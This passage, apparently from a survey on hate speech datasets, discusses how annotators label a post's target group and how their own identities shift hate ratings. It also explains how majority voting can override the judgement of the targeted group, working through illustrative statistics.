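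Without such labels, researchers can search the harmless posts for words such as "Muslim" or "gay". The search would miss the mosque comment and others that name no group. Borkan and colleagues give "same-sex marriage" as an example of a reference that annotators can catch but a list of identity terms might miss.

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a recent dataset, still labels targets only on hateful posts. It contains tweets in 15 African languages, labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Annotators chose one or more targets for each hateful tweet from ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other". The researchers left out the targets of abusive tweets because such tweets are often generic or aimed at one person. That is a reasonable ground for skipping abusive tweets, but neutral tweets about an ethnic group have no target label either, and those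 are the tweets needed to count false positives by group.

Asking for targets on every post does not fully solve the problem if the question is unclear. Mathew and colleagues describe HateXplain's targets in one place as the victims of hateful or offensive speech and in another as the communities a post mentions. Their fairness tests use harmless posts that mention a community. A worker who thought the question was about victims would have answered "none" for those posts, and if two workers did so, the post would not be counted for that group.

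Jigsaw's wording avoids this ambiguity but creates a different one. Suppose a comment praises Christians for their manners and then insults Muslims. It counts as a toxic comment for both groups because it refers to both. If a classifier misses it, recall falls for Christians as well, although the comment attacks only Muslims. To measure both kinds of error properly, annotators would need to answer separate questions about which groups a comment mentions and which it attacks.

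### Overlapping groups

If three annotators read a post that mocks women in headscarves, one may say the target is women, another Muslims, and the third Muslim women. The labels recorded in the corpus depend on which answers the annotators are allowed to give.

| Answer format | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "women" | "Muslims" | "Muslim women" | No target |
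| One choice from a list | Women | Muslims | Women or Muslims | The third annotator's choice |
| Separate boxes | Women | Muslims | Both boxes | Women and Muslims |

Suppose three annotators identify the target of a post as "Muslims", "women" and "Muslim women". If they answer in free text, each answer gets one vote and no target has a majority, even though the annotators partly agree. If they can choose only one category, Muslims or women, the third annotator has to drop half of the answer, and that choice decides the majority. Wang and colleagues note that such exclusive categories cannot adequately express intersectional identities, which combine several characteristics, such as being both Muslim and a woman.

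With separate boxes, a post about Muslim women keeps both labels, since "women" and "Muslims" each get two votes out of three. However, a post that insults women in one sentence and Muslims in the next would get the same labels, so the corpus would not show that the first post is about Muslim women. Soft labels do not help, because both posts score 0.67 for women and 0.67 for Muslims. Even the third annotator's original answer is ambiguous, because ticking both boxes could describe either post.

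One published example in HateXplain insults a Black woman with a slur specifically for Black women, and its recorded targets are "Women, African". A researcher testing how well a classifier protects Black women could collect all posts with both labels, but would have to read them to remove any that attack women and Black people separately.

Taking a majority vote on each target group separately can produce a combination that no annotator chose. If one annotator ticks women and Muslims, another ticks Muslims and immigrants, and a third ticks women and immigrants, each group gets two of the three votes, so the post is labeled with all three targets even though each annotator chose only two.

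### A classifier trained on target answers

Classifiers can still learn a good deal about targets from labels with these weaknesses. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to train classifiers that predict which of the eight kinds of identity a comment is directed at or about. They first removed annotators who failed quality checks, including one on how well annotators identified targets. This left 8,472 of the 11,143 annotators and 39,565 of the 50,070 comments. The filtering probably removed some genuine disagreement about targets along with careless answers.

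Sachdeva and colleagues trained their classifiers on soft labels, where each identity's score was the share of annotators who chose it, and tested them on majority labels. They trained the best classifier with more weight on comments that had more annotators.

The researchers also trained some classifiers on majority labels. With the language model BERT, training on shares instead slightly raised the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.667 to 0.681, but lowered F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.610 to 0.594. The area summarises precision at every level of recall, so it does not depend on one threshold. A classifier trained on shares learns to give contested targets lower scores, which may push some of them below the threshold. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence for either kind of label.

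The best classifier, based on RoBERTa-Large, did well on common targets, with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion. Scores were lower for national origin, politics, disability and age. Precision was generally higher than recall, so the classifier missed targets more often than it flagged ones that were not present. For age, the rarest target, the area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.30, compared with more than 0.80 for the four most common.

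Sachdeva and colleagues consider rarity the likely reason the classifier performed poorly on age, but it is probably not the only one. Disability was the second rarest target, and the classifier still scored above 0.60 on it. Annotators agreed much more about disability than about age (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 for disability and 0.34 for age), so inconsistent labels may also have contributed.

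Results also varied by sub-group, with an F1 of 0.72 for Black people and about 0.65 for women. The classifier recognised comments about transgender people considerably better than comments about men, although the two were about equally common. The researchers do not explain this difference, but it may arise because comments about transgender people use more distinctive words.

Sachdeva and colleagues then tested the main classifier on two other corpora, HateCheck and Gab, without retraining it. HateCheck consists of artificial test sentences, many of which name a group and say something hateful about it. For Gab, the researchers used only the 7,801 posts with a target label and matched Gab's categories to their own as well as they could.

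| Target | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.974 | 0.780 |
| Religion | 0.935 | 0.773 |
| Gender | 0.954 | 0.636 |
| Race | 0.926 | 0.622 |
| Politics | not labelled | 0.557 |
| National origin | 0.941 | 0.402 |
| Disability | 0.957 | 0.237 |

The HateCheck scores show that the classifier could recognise disability and national origin when a sentence named them plainly, so its low scores on Gab have other causes, such as indirect language or the rarity of some targets. Differences between the label schemes may also contribute. For example, the researchers treated Gab's "mental/physical health status" as disability, although an insult about someone's health is not always about a disability. The study cannot separate these causes. Accuracy would have hidden the problem, since it was 97.2% for disability on Gab, even though 96.9% was expected by chance.

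Sachdeva and colleagues also had to exclude every post without a target label from the Gab test, because their classifier recognises groups in harmless and supportive posts too. If it had correctly found a religious group in a harmless Gab post, the answer would have been marked wrong because the post's target field was empty.

The classifier also had difficulty with comments that had two targets. The most common pairs were race with national origin and gender with sexual orientation, but the classifier did best on less related pairs, such as age with sexual orientation, even though these were rarer. It did much worse on national origin with politics than on some pairs with fewer examples. The question about targets did not distinguish a comment about a Black woman from one about a Black person and a woman, so the classifier could not learn that distinction.

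Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that corpora share a standard notion of a target. Their corpus counts people whom a comment supports as targets, while others count only people whom a post attacks. Corpora may also differ in whether they record how a comment targets people, such as through threats, profanity or sarcasm. The researchers call for standard definitions and for questions that separate intersectional targets from multiple ones. They also suggest asking annotators to explain their answers and measuring targeting on a scale, like the one for hate. A scale might help with the mosque comment, which is more clearly about Muslims than a complaint about housing, but less clearly so than a comment that names them.

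Wang and colleagues are sceptical of standardisation for hate speech in general. They argue that every definition reflects its creators' purposes, and that researchers should document their choices instead of looking for one complete definition. Their position is compatible with standardising target labels if corpus creators state plainly whether a target is someone a post mentions, addresses or attacks. Researchers could then at least tell which labels they can combine.

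### How wrong target labels hide unfairness

Researchers check whether a classifier protects two groups equally well by comparing its recall on hateful posts about each, a comparison that depends on the target labels. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness measures assume reliable test labels, and that this assumption does not always hold.

Suppose a test set has 100 hateful posts about each of two groups. A classifier catches 90 posts about the first group and 60 about the second, so recall is 0.90 and 0.60. Now suppose annotators swapped 20% of the target labels each way. The 100 posts labelled with the first group include 80 that belong there, of which the classifier caught 72, and 20 that belong to the second group, of which it caught 12. The measured recall is:

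first group: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

second group: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66

With 20% of labels swapped between the two groups, the true gap of 0.30 is measured as 0.18. The gap looks smaller because each group's figure now partly describes the other group, not because the classifier is fairer. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus twice the share of swapped labels, so it would be 0.24 with 10% swapped and zero with 50% swapped.

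The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The two groups have equally many hateful posts.
- Each post has exactly one of the two targets.
- Annotators swap labels equally often in both directions.
- The hate labels are correct.
- Within each group, the classifier is as likely to catch a post with a swapped label as any other.

Swapped target labels can distort recall comparisons more when the groups differ in size. If a classifier has a recall of 0.90 on 900 hateful posts about one group and 0.60 on 100 about another, and 20% of the labels in each group are swapped, the posts labeled as targeting the smaller group will include 180 about the larger group and only 80 about the smaller one. Measured recall is then 0.89 for the larger group and 0.81 for the smaller one, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08.

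The last assumption is also doubtful, because a post with an unclear target may be harder to classify too. In the example with two groups of 100 posts, suppose annotators' only errors are to label five of the first group's posts as being about the second group, and the classifier misses all five. The first group's recall rises to 90/95, or 0.95, and the second group's falls to 60/105, or 0.57. The measured gap is then 0.38, while the true gap is 0.30. Wrong target labels therefore tend to hide unfairness when the errors are random and balanced, but they can exaggerate it when they are not.

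These percentages are illustrative. Agreement figures cannot replace them, because two annotators can agree on the wrong group and kappa does not show which groups they confuse. To estimate the distortion in a real corpus, researchers could have people from the groups concerned relabel a sample of posts. They could then count the swaps in each direction and compare the classifier's recall on the swapped posts with its recall on the rest.

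Artificial test sentences avoid disagreement about the target because their writers choose it. Borkan and colleagues tested classifiers on 77,000 such sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms. They found less variation between groups on these sentences than on real comments, which are more diverse but may also have noisier labels.

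## How the target's and the annotator's identity change the hate label

When a corpus records the identities of both a post's target and its annotators, researchers can test whether people judge hate differently if it attacks their own group. The published results conflict. In one large corpus, annotators gave higher hate ratings to comments about their own race. In a newer one, posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women seemed more harmful to annotators outside those groups than to members. Researchers also disagree about how much demographic groups can explain an annotator's behaviour.

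### Separating the comment from the annotator

Comparing average ratings can mislead. If Black annotators happened to be given more hateful comments to rate than white annotators, their average rating would be higher even if both groups judged the same way. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method that examiners also use to adjust for strict and lenient essay markers. The paper is by the team that trained the target classifiers described in the previous section, and it uses the same corpus, Measuring Hate Speech.

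For each of the corpus's ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or violent, the model describes the choice between two neighbouring answers, for example "agree" and "strongly agree". If p(k) is the probability of the higher answer and p(k−1) that of the lower one, then

log [p(k) / p(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A question about genocide is "difficult" because only extremely hateful comments get a high rating on it.
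- α is the severity of the annotator. A severe annotator needs a more hateful comment before choosing a higher rating, so high severity means fewer hate labels.
- τ is the difficulty of the response, which is larger when annotators rarely choose the higher answer.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the response has a difficulty of 0.2. If the annotator's severity is 0.3, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, so the two answers are equally likely. If the annotator's severity is −0.3, the log-odds are 0.6, so the probability of the higher answer is 65%.

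The model estimates all four quantities from the annotators' answers, without an outside standard for hatefulness, so it can only show how annotators differ from one another. If every annotator were harsher on comments about white people, the model could not distinguish this from the comments being more hateful.

### Each annotator's lean

Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model once to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and once to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people. They held the difficulties constant so that both results were on the same scale. Each annotator who had rated both kinds of comment, 4,276 people in all, therefore had two severities. The difference between them is the annotator's lean:

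lean = severity on white-targeting comments − severity on Black-targeting comments

A positive lean means that the annotator gives higher hate ratings when the target is Black than when the target is white, for comments of equal estimated hatefulness. The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. Converted from logarithms, these are odds ratios of 1.42 and 0.97. If a typical Black annotator were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers about a white-targeting comment, the probability of the higher answer would be 59% for an equally hateful comment about Black people. For a typical white annotator it would be 49%. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient towards comments about their own race, but its figures and its other conclusions show the opposite.)

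Leans varied widely among both Black and white annotators, and many leaned the opposite way from their group's median. Some of this spread is probably noise. The 4,276 annotators rated fewer than two white-targeting comments each on average, so one unusual comment could change a person's lean considerably. When Sachdeva and colleagues instead added a separate adjustment for each annotator and target group to a single model, most adjustments were not significantly different from zero. The group medians are more reliable because they summarise many people.

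Liberals also leaned more towards Black-targeting comments than conservatives did, as did women compared with men, queer annotators compared with straight annotators, and non-religious annotators compared with Christians. Income and education made no significant difference. The researchers report the largest effects for race, although the p-value was lower for the difference between liberals and conservatives (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) than for the difference between Black and white annotators (1.3 × 10⁻⁴). P-values depend on group size as well as effect size. Being Black correlated only weakly with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer, so race does not explain the other differences.

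*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) also links annotators' ideology to their ratings. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If the judgements of other annotators are the standard, a corpus with mostly conservative annotators could therefore have too few hate labels on attacks against Black people and too many on posts by Black people.

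Sachdeva and colleagues then extended the analysis to eight racial categories, using 55,603 annotations. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all gave significantly higher ratings to comments about their own group. Latino annotators did not, although the analysis included plenty of data for them.

These results depend on the target labels, because the researchers used them to select the comments. Annotators agreed more about targets than about hate, but still far from perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.60 and 0.75. The researchers point out that an annotator's identity may influence the target label too. If Black annotators are more likely to recognise a veiled attack as about Black people, the Black-targeting set may be missing some comments that only they understood as racist.

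### The same corpus with a single question

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed the same corpus with a simpler method. They used only the question of whether a comment was hate speech, which annotators could answer with "yes", "no" or "maybe". For each group, they compared its members' labels with other annotators' labels on the same posts and calculated two measures:

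prevalence = share of comparisons in which the labels differ

intensity = (group higher − group lower) / (group higher + group lower)

If 100 comparisons include 80 matching labels, 15 in which the group's label is higher and 5 in which it is lower, prevalence is 0.20 and intensity is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. Intensity ranges from −1 to 1. It can be close to zero even when people disagree often, if the disagreements go both ways in about equal numbers.

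For posts about the annotators' own group, 16 of 29 comparisons showed a significant difference, with in-group annotators giving higher hate labels in 10 and lower ones in 6. In most cases the intensity was at most 0.25 in either direction, so Giorgi and colleagues call the tendency mild. Differences were larger for transgender people, older people and Mormons.

An example from Sachdeva and colleagues may explain why the single question gave weaker results than the Rasch model. More than 50 annotators rated a comment claiming that women do not need to be funny to find sexual partners. Women rated it as significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech. Asking annotators ten questions can reveal differences like this that a yes-or-no hate label misses.

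Giorgi and colleagues also compared annotators on posts about groups other than their own. Of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, 900 showed significant differences. Older annotators tended to give higher hate labels than younger ones, whoever the target was. Transgender women gave higher labels than others to posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, which suggests that simply dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders misses ties between related communities.

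The number of significant results probably exaggerates the role of demographics. The researchers corrected for the large number of tests, but each annotator supplied about 17 labels, and their test treats labels as independent. In a small group, a few unusually strict people can make the whole group appear strict. The Rasch model reduces this problem by estimating each person's severity. Both papers use the same corpus, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

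### Identical words about different groups

Even a good statistical model cannot guarantee that comments about two groups are comparable. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) avoided this problem in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* by writing comments that differed only in the name of the group. American participants saw 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments under a news story and flagged those they would normally report.

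In an experiment with 316 Democrats and Republicans, participants flagged 50.5% of the abuse against their own party and 43.8% of the abuse against the other. The difference came entirely from Republicans, who flagged 54.9% of abuse against Republicans and 41.8% of abuse against Democrats. Democrats flagged about 46% of both. In similar experiments on vaccination, climate change and abortion, participants also flagged more of the abuse against their own side. The largest gap was in an experiment on abuse of women who supported or opposed abortion rights, where participants flagged 65.4% of abuse against women on their own side and 53.7% against women on the other.

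Because the wording was the same, the gap cannot come from differences in how hateful the comments were. This is the clearest evidence that a match between reader and target can itself raise the rate of abuse reports. But Enock and colleagues studied political parties and opinion groups, and their participants did not have to apply a definition of hate. Annotators with strict guidelines may behave differently, and so may members of racial or religious groups.

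### Stereotypes about the group under attack

People who do not belong to a group also differ in how they see it. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, tested whether these views affect hate labels. They started from a social psychology theory that stereotypes vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth (whether the group is seen as friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether it is seen as capable).

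For Study 1, the researchers recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on whether they understood the definition of hate speech. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. They used an eight-point scale to rate friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The average of the first three ratings measured warmth, and intelligence alone measured competence.

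Participants then labelled 56 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. Davani and colleagues chose posts on which the corpus's original annotators had disagreed. Participants' opinions about a group could affect their labels for these posts more than their labels for openly violent ones, so the effects may be smaller in an ordinary corpus.

Participants gave more hate labels to posts about groups they considered more competent. Each additional point of perceived competence went with 3% more hate labels, which adds up to about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. A participant who marked three of the seven posts about a group as hateful at the lowest rating would be expected to mark about 3.7 at the highest. Each participant's tendency to choose "hate", as estimated by a Rasch model, also rose with perceived competence. Perceived warmth had no significant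 effect on either measure.

For each additional point of competence a participant attributed to a group, the odds that they disagreed with others about posts on that group were also about 25% lower. (The printed formula for this measure counts participants who agree, but the text describes it as disagreement throughout, so the formula is probably wrong.) Davani and colleagues suggest that people tend to protect groups they respect and ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent, but they did not test this explanation directly. Part of the competence effect could also be an in-group effect, since participants may rate a group as intelligent because they belong to it, and the published models include perceived warmth and competence but not group membership.

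Study 2 used the full Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained annotators produced 91,967 labels. The researchers measured stereotypes in language because they did not have these annotators' own opinions of each group. They used numerical representations of words, learned from Wikipedia, to calculate how closely each group's name was associated with 192 words for competence and 184 for warmth. "Man" had the strongest association with competence, at 0.22. They then analysed the 5,535 posts that named at least one group.

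As in Study 1, annotators disagreed less about groups associated with competence. However, posts about these groups were less likely to have a majority hate label, the reverse of the result for novices. A 0.05 higher association score went with roughly 23% lower odds of disagreement and 32% lower odds of a hate label. The estimate for hate labels is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 52% lower odds.

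| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 857 novices | 18 trained annotators |
| Posts | 56, seven per group | 5,535, unevenly spread across groups |
| Measure of competence | Each participant's own rating | Word associations in Wikipedia |
| Hate labels for "competent" groups | More | Fewer |
| Disagreement about "competent" groups | Less | Less |

Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to attacks on groups that society stereotypes as incompetent. Alternatively, Gab users may have written more hateful posts about those groups. Differences in the posts could not explain differences between participants in Study 1, because everyone labelled the same posts. But Study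 2 compared groups with different competence scores, and the posts about those groups also differed.

The second explanation could account for the reversal even if novices and trained annotators judged identically. Suppose Gab users attack immigrants in 30% of posts that mention them and engineers in 5%. Accurate annotators would give more hate labels to posts about immigrants, whatever they thought of either group. Researchers could test whether annotators' training matters by asking the trained annotators to rate the eight groups and label the 56 posts from Study 1. Davani and colleagues also tested whether the same stereotypes predict classifiers' errors, but those results depend on how the classifiers were trained as well as on the annotators.

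### When outsiders see more harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus designed to compare how members of a group and outsiders rate posts about that group. The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States and collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders, on a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). The researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

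Insiders and outsiders labeled 27.5% of posts differently. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "amplified harm" if only the outsiders found the post toxic, and "missed harm" if only the insiders did. Amplified harm was more common overall.

| Group in the post | More common disagreement |
|---|---|
| Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women, Jewish people | Only outsiders found the post toxic |
| Asian people | Only insiders found the post toxic |
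| Latino people, Mexicans, Muslims | Neither clearly |

Small panels often disagree by chance, so the 27.5% figure alone does not show that identity matters. If 70% of both insiders and outsiders considered a post toxic, two random panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. The evidence that identity matters is the imbalance between missed and amplified harm, which would be about equally common if only chance were at work.

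Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become so alert to prejudice against some groups that outsiders overestimate the harm. The instructions may have contributed, because annotators had to say whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Outsiders had to guess without the personal experience that insiders could draw on, and those who were unsure may have given a high rating rather than risk dismissing someone else's hurt.

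The posts were also unusual because they were machine-generated statements about minorities, taken from the ToxiGen collection. For most of them, the researchers had a language model write an earlier comment and a reply, to imitate a conversation. These conversations reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Only 40% of the posts were toxic by the corpus's labels, so many mentioned a group without attacking it. Insiders may be better at recognising such mentions as harmless.

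An earlier study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), suggests the opposite for one of the same groups. It used separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did, according to a summary in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023).

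Two proposals to defer to the targeted group would move the labels on text about Black people in opposite directions. Suvarna and colleagues recommend using insiders' labels as the standard for toxicity, which in their corpus would mean fewer toxic labels on posts about Black people than outsiders would give. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend training majority-group annotators to be as sensitive as the minorities concerned, which in their corpus would mean higher hate ratings for comments about Black people.

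### How much demographics explain

Some researchers doubt that annotators' demographics deserve this much attention. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed sexism labels on English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The content of the tweets accounted for about 92% of the variation in labels, leaving at most 8% for the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

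Demographics can still matter for contested tweets even if they explain only a small share of the total variation. Most of the variation in any corpus comes from the difference between plainly sexist tweets and plainly harmless ones, on which nearly everyone agrees. A majority vote can change only on tweets that divide annotators, and the 92% figure does not measure how much demographics matter for those tweets.

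Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict an individual annotator's labels. The ecological fallacy in their title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, with a separate output for each annotator. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over either the original model or the random groups. For women, for example, macro F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

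The original model had already learned from about 22 labels per annotator, so this experiment shows only that demographics add little once an annotator's own labels are available. Demographics might still help predict a new annotator's labels. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed Measuring Hate Speech with a model that accounts for each annotator's general strictness and each comment's general hatefulness. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own, either there or in POPQUORN, a corpus of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. But some combinations did. In Measuring Hate Speech, older annotators gave lower hate ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analysis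 that looked only at age could have missed both effects because they partly cancel out.

This is compatible with the tendencies that Sachdeva and colleagues found in the same corpus. Suppose that members of a group rate attacks on their own group one point higher than other people do, but judge everything else the same way. If one post in ten attacks their group, their average rating will be only 0.1 points higher. Maurer and colleagues included more than 300 linguistic features of the comments, such as slurs and negative words, but not the target labels, so they did not test whether a match between annotator and target matters. Their model also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a missing effect may be too small to detect.

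Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, object more fundamentally that some disagreement cannot be attributed to any group of annotators. They measured polarisation by looking for separate peaks in the ratings of a comment. The score is 0 if ratings cluster around a single value and 1 if there are two equally high peaks with a gap between them. For each comment, they searched all possible groups of at least three annotators for the one with the lowest polarisation. They called any polarisation that remained in that group "inherent".

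Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. Every group of three or more of them is polarised, because its ratings include a gap of at least two points. The lowest polarisation score is 0.5, so dividing the annotators by race, gender or anything else cannot reduce it to zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many such comments in two corpora with about five annotators per comment, but none in two corpora of chatbot conversations with about 70 or more.

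The definition of inherent polarisation largely explains the difference. On a five-point scale, any 11 ratings must include three identical ones, which have no polarisation, so inherent polarisation is impossible with 11 or more annotators. Its presence in the smaller panels shows that five ratings are too few to reveal a group's shared opinion, but it is not evidence that the group has none.

A second test in the same paper is more informative about demographics. It compares polarisation within a real group, such as women, with polarisation within random groups of the same size, averaged over many comments. In each of the four corpora, polarisation differed significantly from chance for gender, race or both. In the largest corpus, the differences were clearest for transgender and African American annotators, but the figure for transgender annotators is based on only 31 annotations. The paper's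 formula and explanation are inconsistent about what positive and negative scores mean, so the results show that these groups differ from random ones, but it is unclear how.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough for reasonably reliable results. With the three to five typical of corpora in this field, researchers can detect average differences between groups across thousands of posts, but they cannot explain why annotators disagreed about a particular post.

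### What would reconcile the results

Annotators' demographics can be poor predictors of individual labels and still shift the average label for posts about a particular group. Conflicting findings about the direction of that shift are harder to reconcile.

| Study | Posts | Question | In-group annotators compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Real comments | Ten questions about hatefulness | Higher for four racial groups |
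| Giorgi and colleagues | The same comments | Is it hate speech? | Higher for 10 groups, lower for 6 |
| Enock and colleagues | Abuse and criticism with the target swapped | Would you report it? | Higher overall, but not on every side |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Machine-generated statements | Would it be toxic to the target group? | Lower for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, higher for Asian people |

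The wording of the question is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could show the same posts to insiders and outsiders, asking a random half of each group whether the post is hateful and the other half whether the target group would find it toxic. If outsiders rate posts about Black people higher only when they guess the target group's reaction, the wording explains much of the conflict.

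Insiders may also distinguish more sharply than outsiders between real attacks and harmless mentions, rating the attacks higher and the harmless mentions lower. They would then look more sensitive than outsiders in a corpus full of attacks and less sensitive in one full of awkward but harmless statements. To test this, researchers would need posts ranging from friendly remarks to open threats, and would check whether the gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings changes direction across that range. They would need to rank the posts by a separate panel's judgements, because a ranking based on the ratings being compared would itself be affected by the gap.

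Outsiders may also differ in ideology. Liberals and conservatives judged attacks on Black people differently in Measuring Hate Speech, so a pool of mostly liberal outsiders could rate such posts higher than a more conservative pool. Researchers would have to record ideology and compare insiders with outsiders of similar views. Personal experience of abuse may matter too, but only seven of 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues mention annotators' previous experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

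## What is lost when annotators' votes become one label

Annotators who belong to the group a post targets sometimes disagree with other annotators about whether the post is hateful, but most corpora publish only one label per post. When members of the targeted group are a small share of the annotators, outsiders' votes usually decide that label. Recruiting more annotators from the same pool does not help, because it only makes the label reflect the outsiders' view more reliably.

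### How corpora settle disagreement

The counts below come from Wang and colleagues' survey of 135 datasets. They add up to more than 135 because some datasets combined several methods.

| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Not reported | 31 |
| Additional annotators | 27 |
| Not applicable | 16 |
| Other rules | 12 |
| Discarding disputed posts | 9 |
| Discussion meetings | 8 |

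Other rules include counting a tie as hateful and requiring more or fewer hateful votes than a majority. In AfriHate, a corpus of tweets in African languages, four annotators split 2–2 on some tweets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that AfriHate's creators gave "hate" priority in such ties.

The same votes can produce different labels, depending on how they are combined. If two of five annotators call a post hateful, a majority vote labels it not hateful, while a two-vote threshold labels it hateful. A team that discards disputed posts would remove it from the corpus, and a team that uses soft labels would record 0.4, the share of annotators who called it hateful. Users of the 31 datasets with no reported method cannot tell which method the creators used.

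Wang and colleagues consider discussion more robust than voting, because a vote leaves the reasons for a disagreement unexamined. They also warn that discarding disputed posts removes the ambiguous cases. A classifier tested on the remaining posts will probably score better than it would on a platform, where it also has to classify ambiguous posts.

### When the targeted group is a minority of annotators

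Suppose that 15% of a large pool of annotators belong to the group that a post attacks. Each in-group annotator calls the post hateful with probability 0.80, and each of the others does so with probability 0.35. These figures are illustrative. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator votes "hateful" is

p = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.35 = 0.4175

If three annotators vote independently, the probability of a hateful majority is

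3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.38

With five annotators it is 0.35. If all three annotators belonged to the targeted group, it would be 0.90.

The label of this post depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel. About 61% of three-person panels have no in-group annotator, and they label the post hateful 28% of the time. The rate rises to 49% with one in-group annotator and 75% with two. Only 6% of panels have an in-group majority.

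More annotators would solve the problem if the disagreement were random error. If everyone considered the post hateful but each annotator clicked the wrong answer 20% of the time, each vote would be "hateful" with probability 0.80, as it was for the in-group annotators. Correct votes would then be more likely to outnumber mistakes in a larger panel.

| Annotators | Hateful majority, mixed pool | Hateful majority, random mistakes |
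|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 90% |
| 5 | 35% | 94% |
| 15 | 26% | over 99% |
| 101 | 5% | almost 100% |

In both columns, a larger panel brings the result closer to the view of the whole pool. The mixed pool leans towards "not hateful" because p is below one half, so a larger panel outvotes the targeted group more reliably. In this example, p would pass one half only if the group made up more than a third of the pool. A team could also recruit in-group annotators for each post, but it would first have to know whom the post targets.

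The 101 annotators' majority label is right if the standard is what the general population thinks, since most people in the pool did not find the post hateful, but it is almost always wrong if the standard is the targeted group's judgement. A vote dominated by people outside the group would also add hate labels that the group would reject. In the ModelCitizens corpus, outsiders found some posts toxic that members of the targeted group considered harmless.

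With a large panel, a soft label would approach 0.42, so it would still show that many people found the post hateful. It would not show that those votes came disproportionately from the group it attacked, because a pool in which everyone was equally unsure would produce the same 0.42.

### Bias that annotators share

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove a more general result about majority votes. They divide items into two sets, for example comments that mention a discriminated group and comments that do not, and define the demographic parity gap as

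gap = | share labelled toxic in one set − share labelled toxic in the other |

Each annotator has such a gap, and so do the combined labels. Singer and colleagues show that annotators' gaps can accumulate when a small crowd decides by majority vote. When all annotators lean the same way, the upper limit on the combined gap grows with the square root of the number of annotators until it reaches 1.

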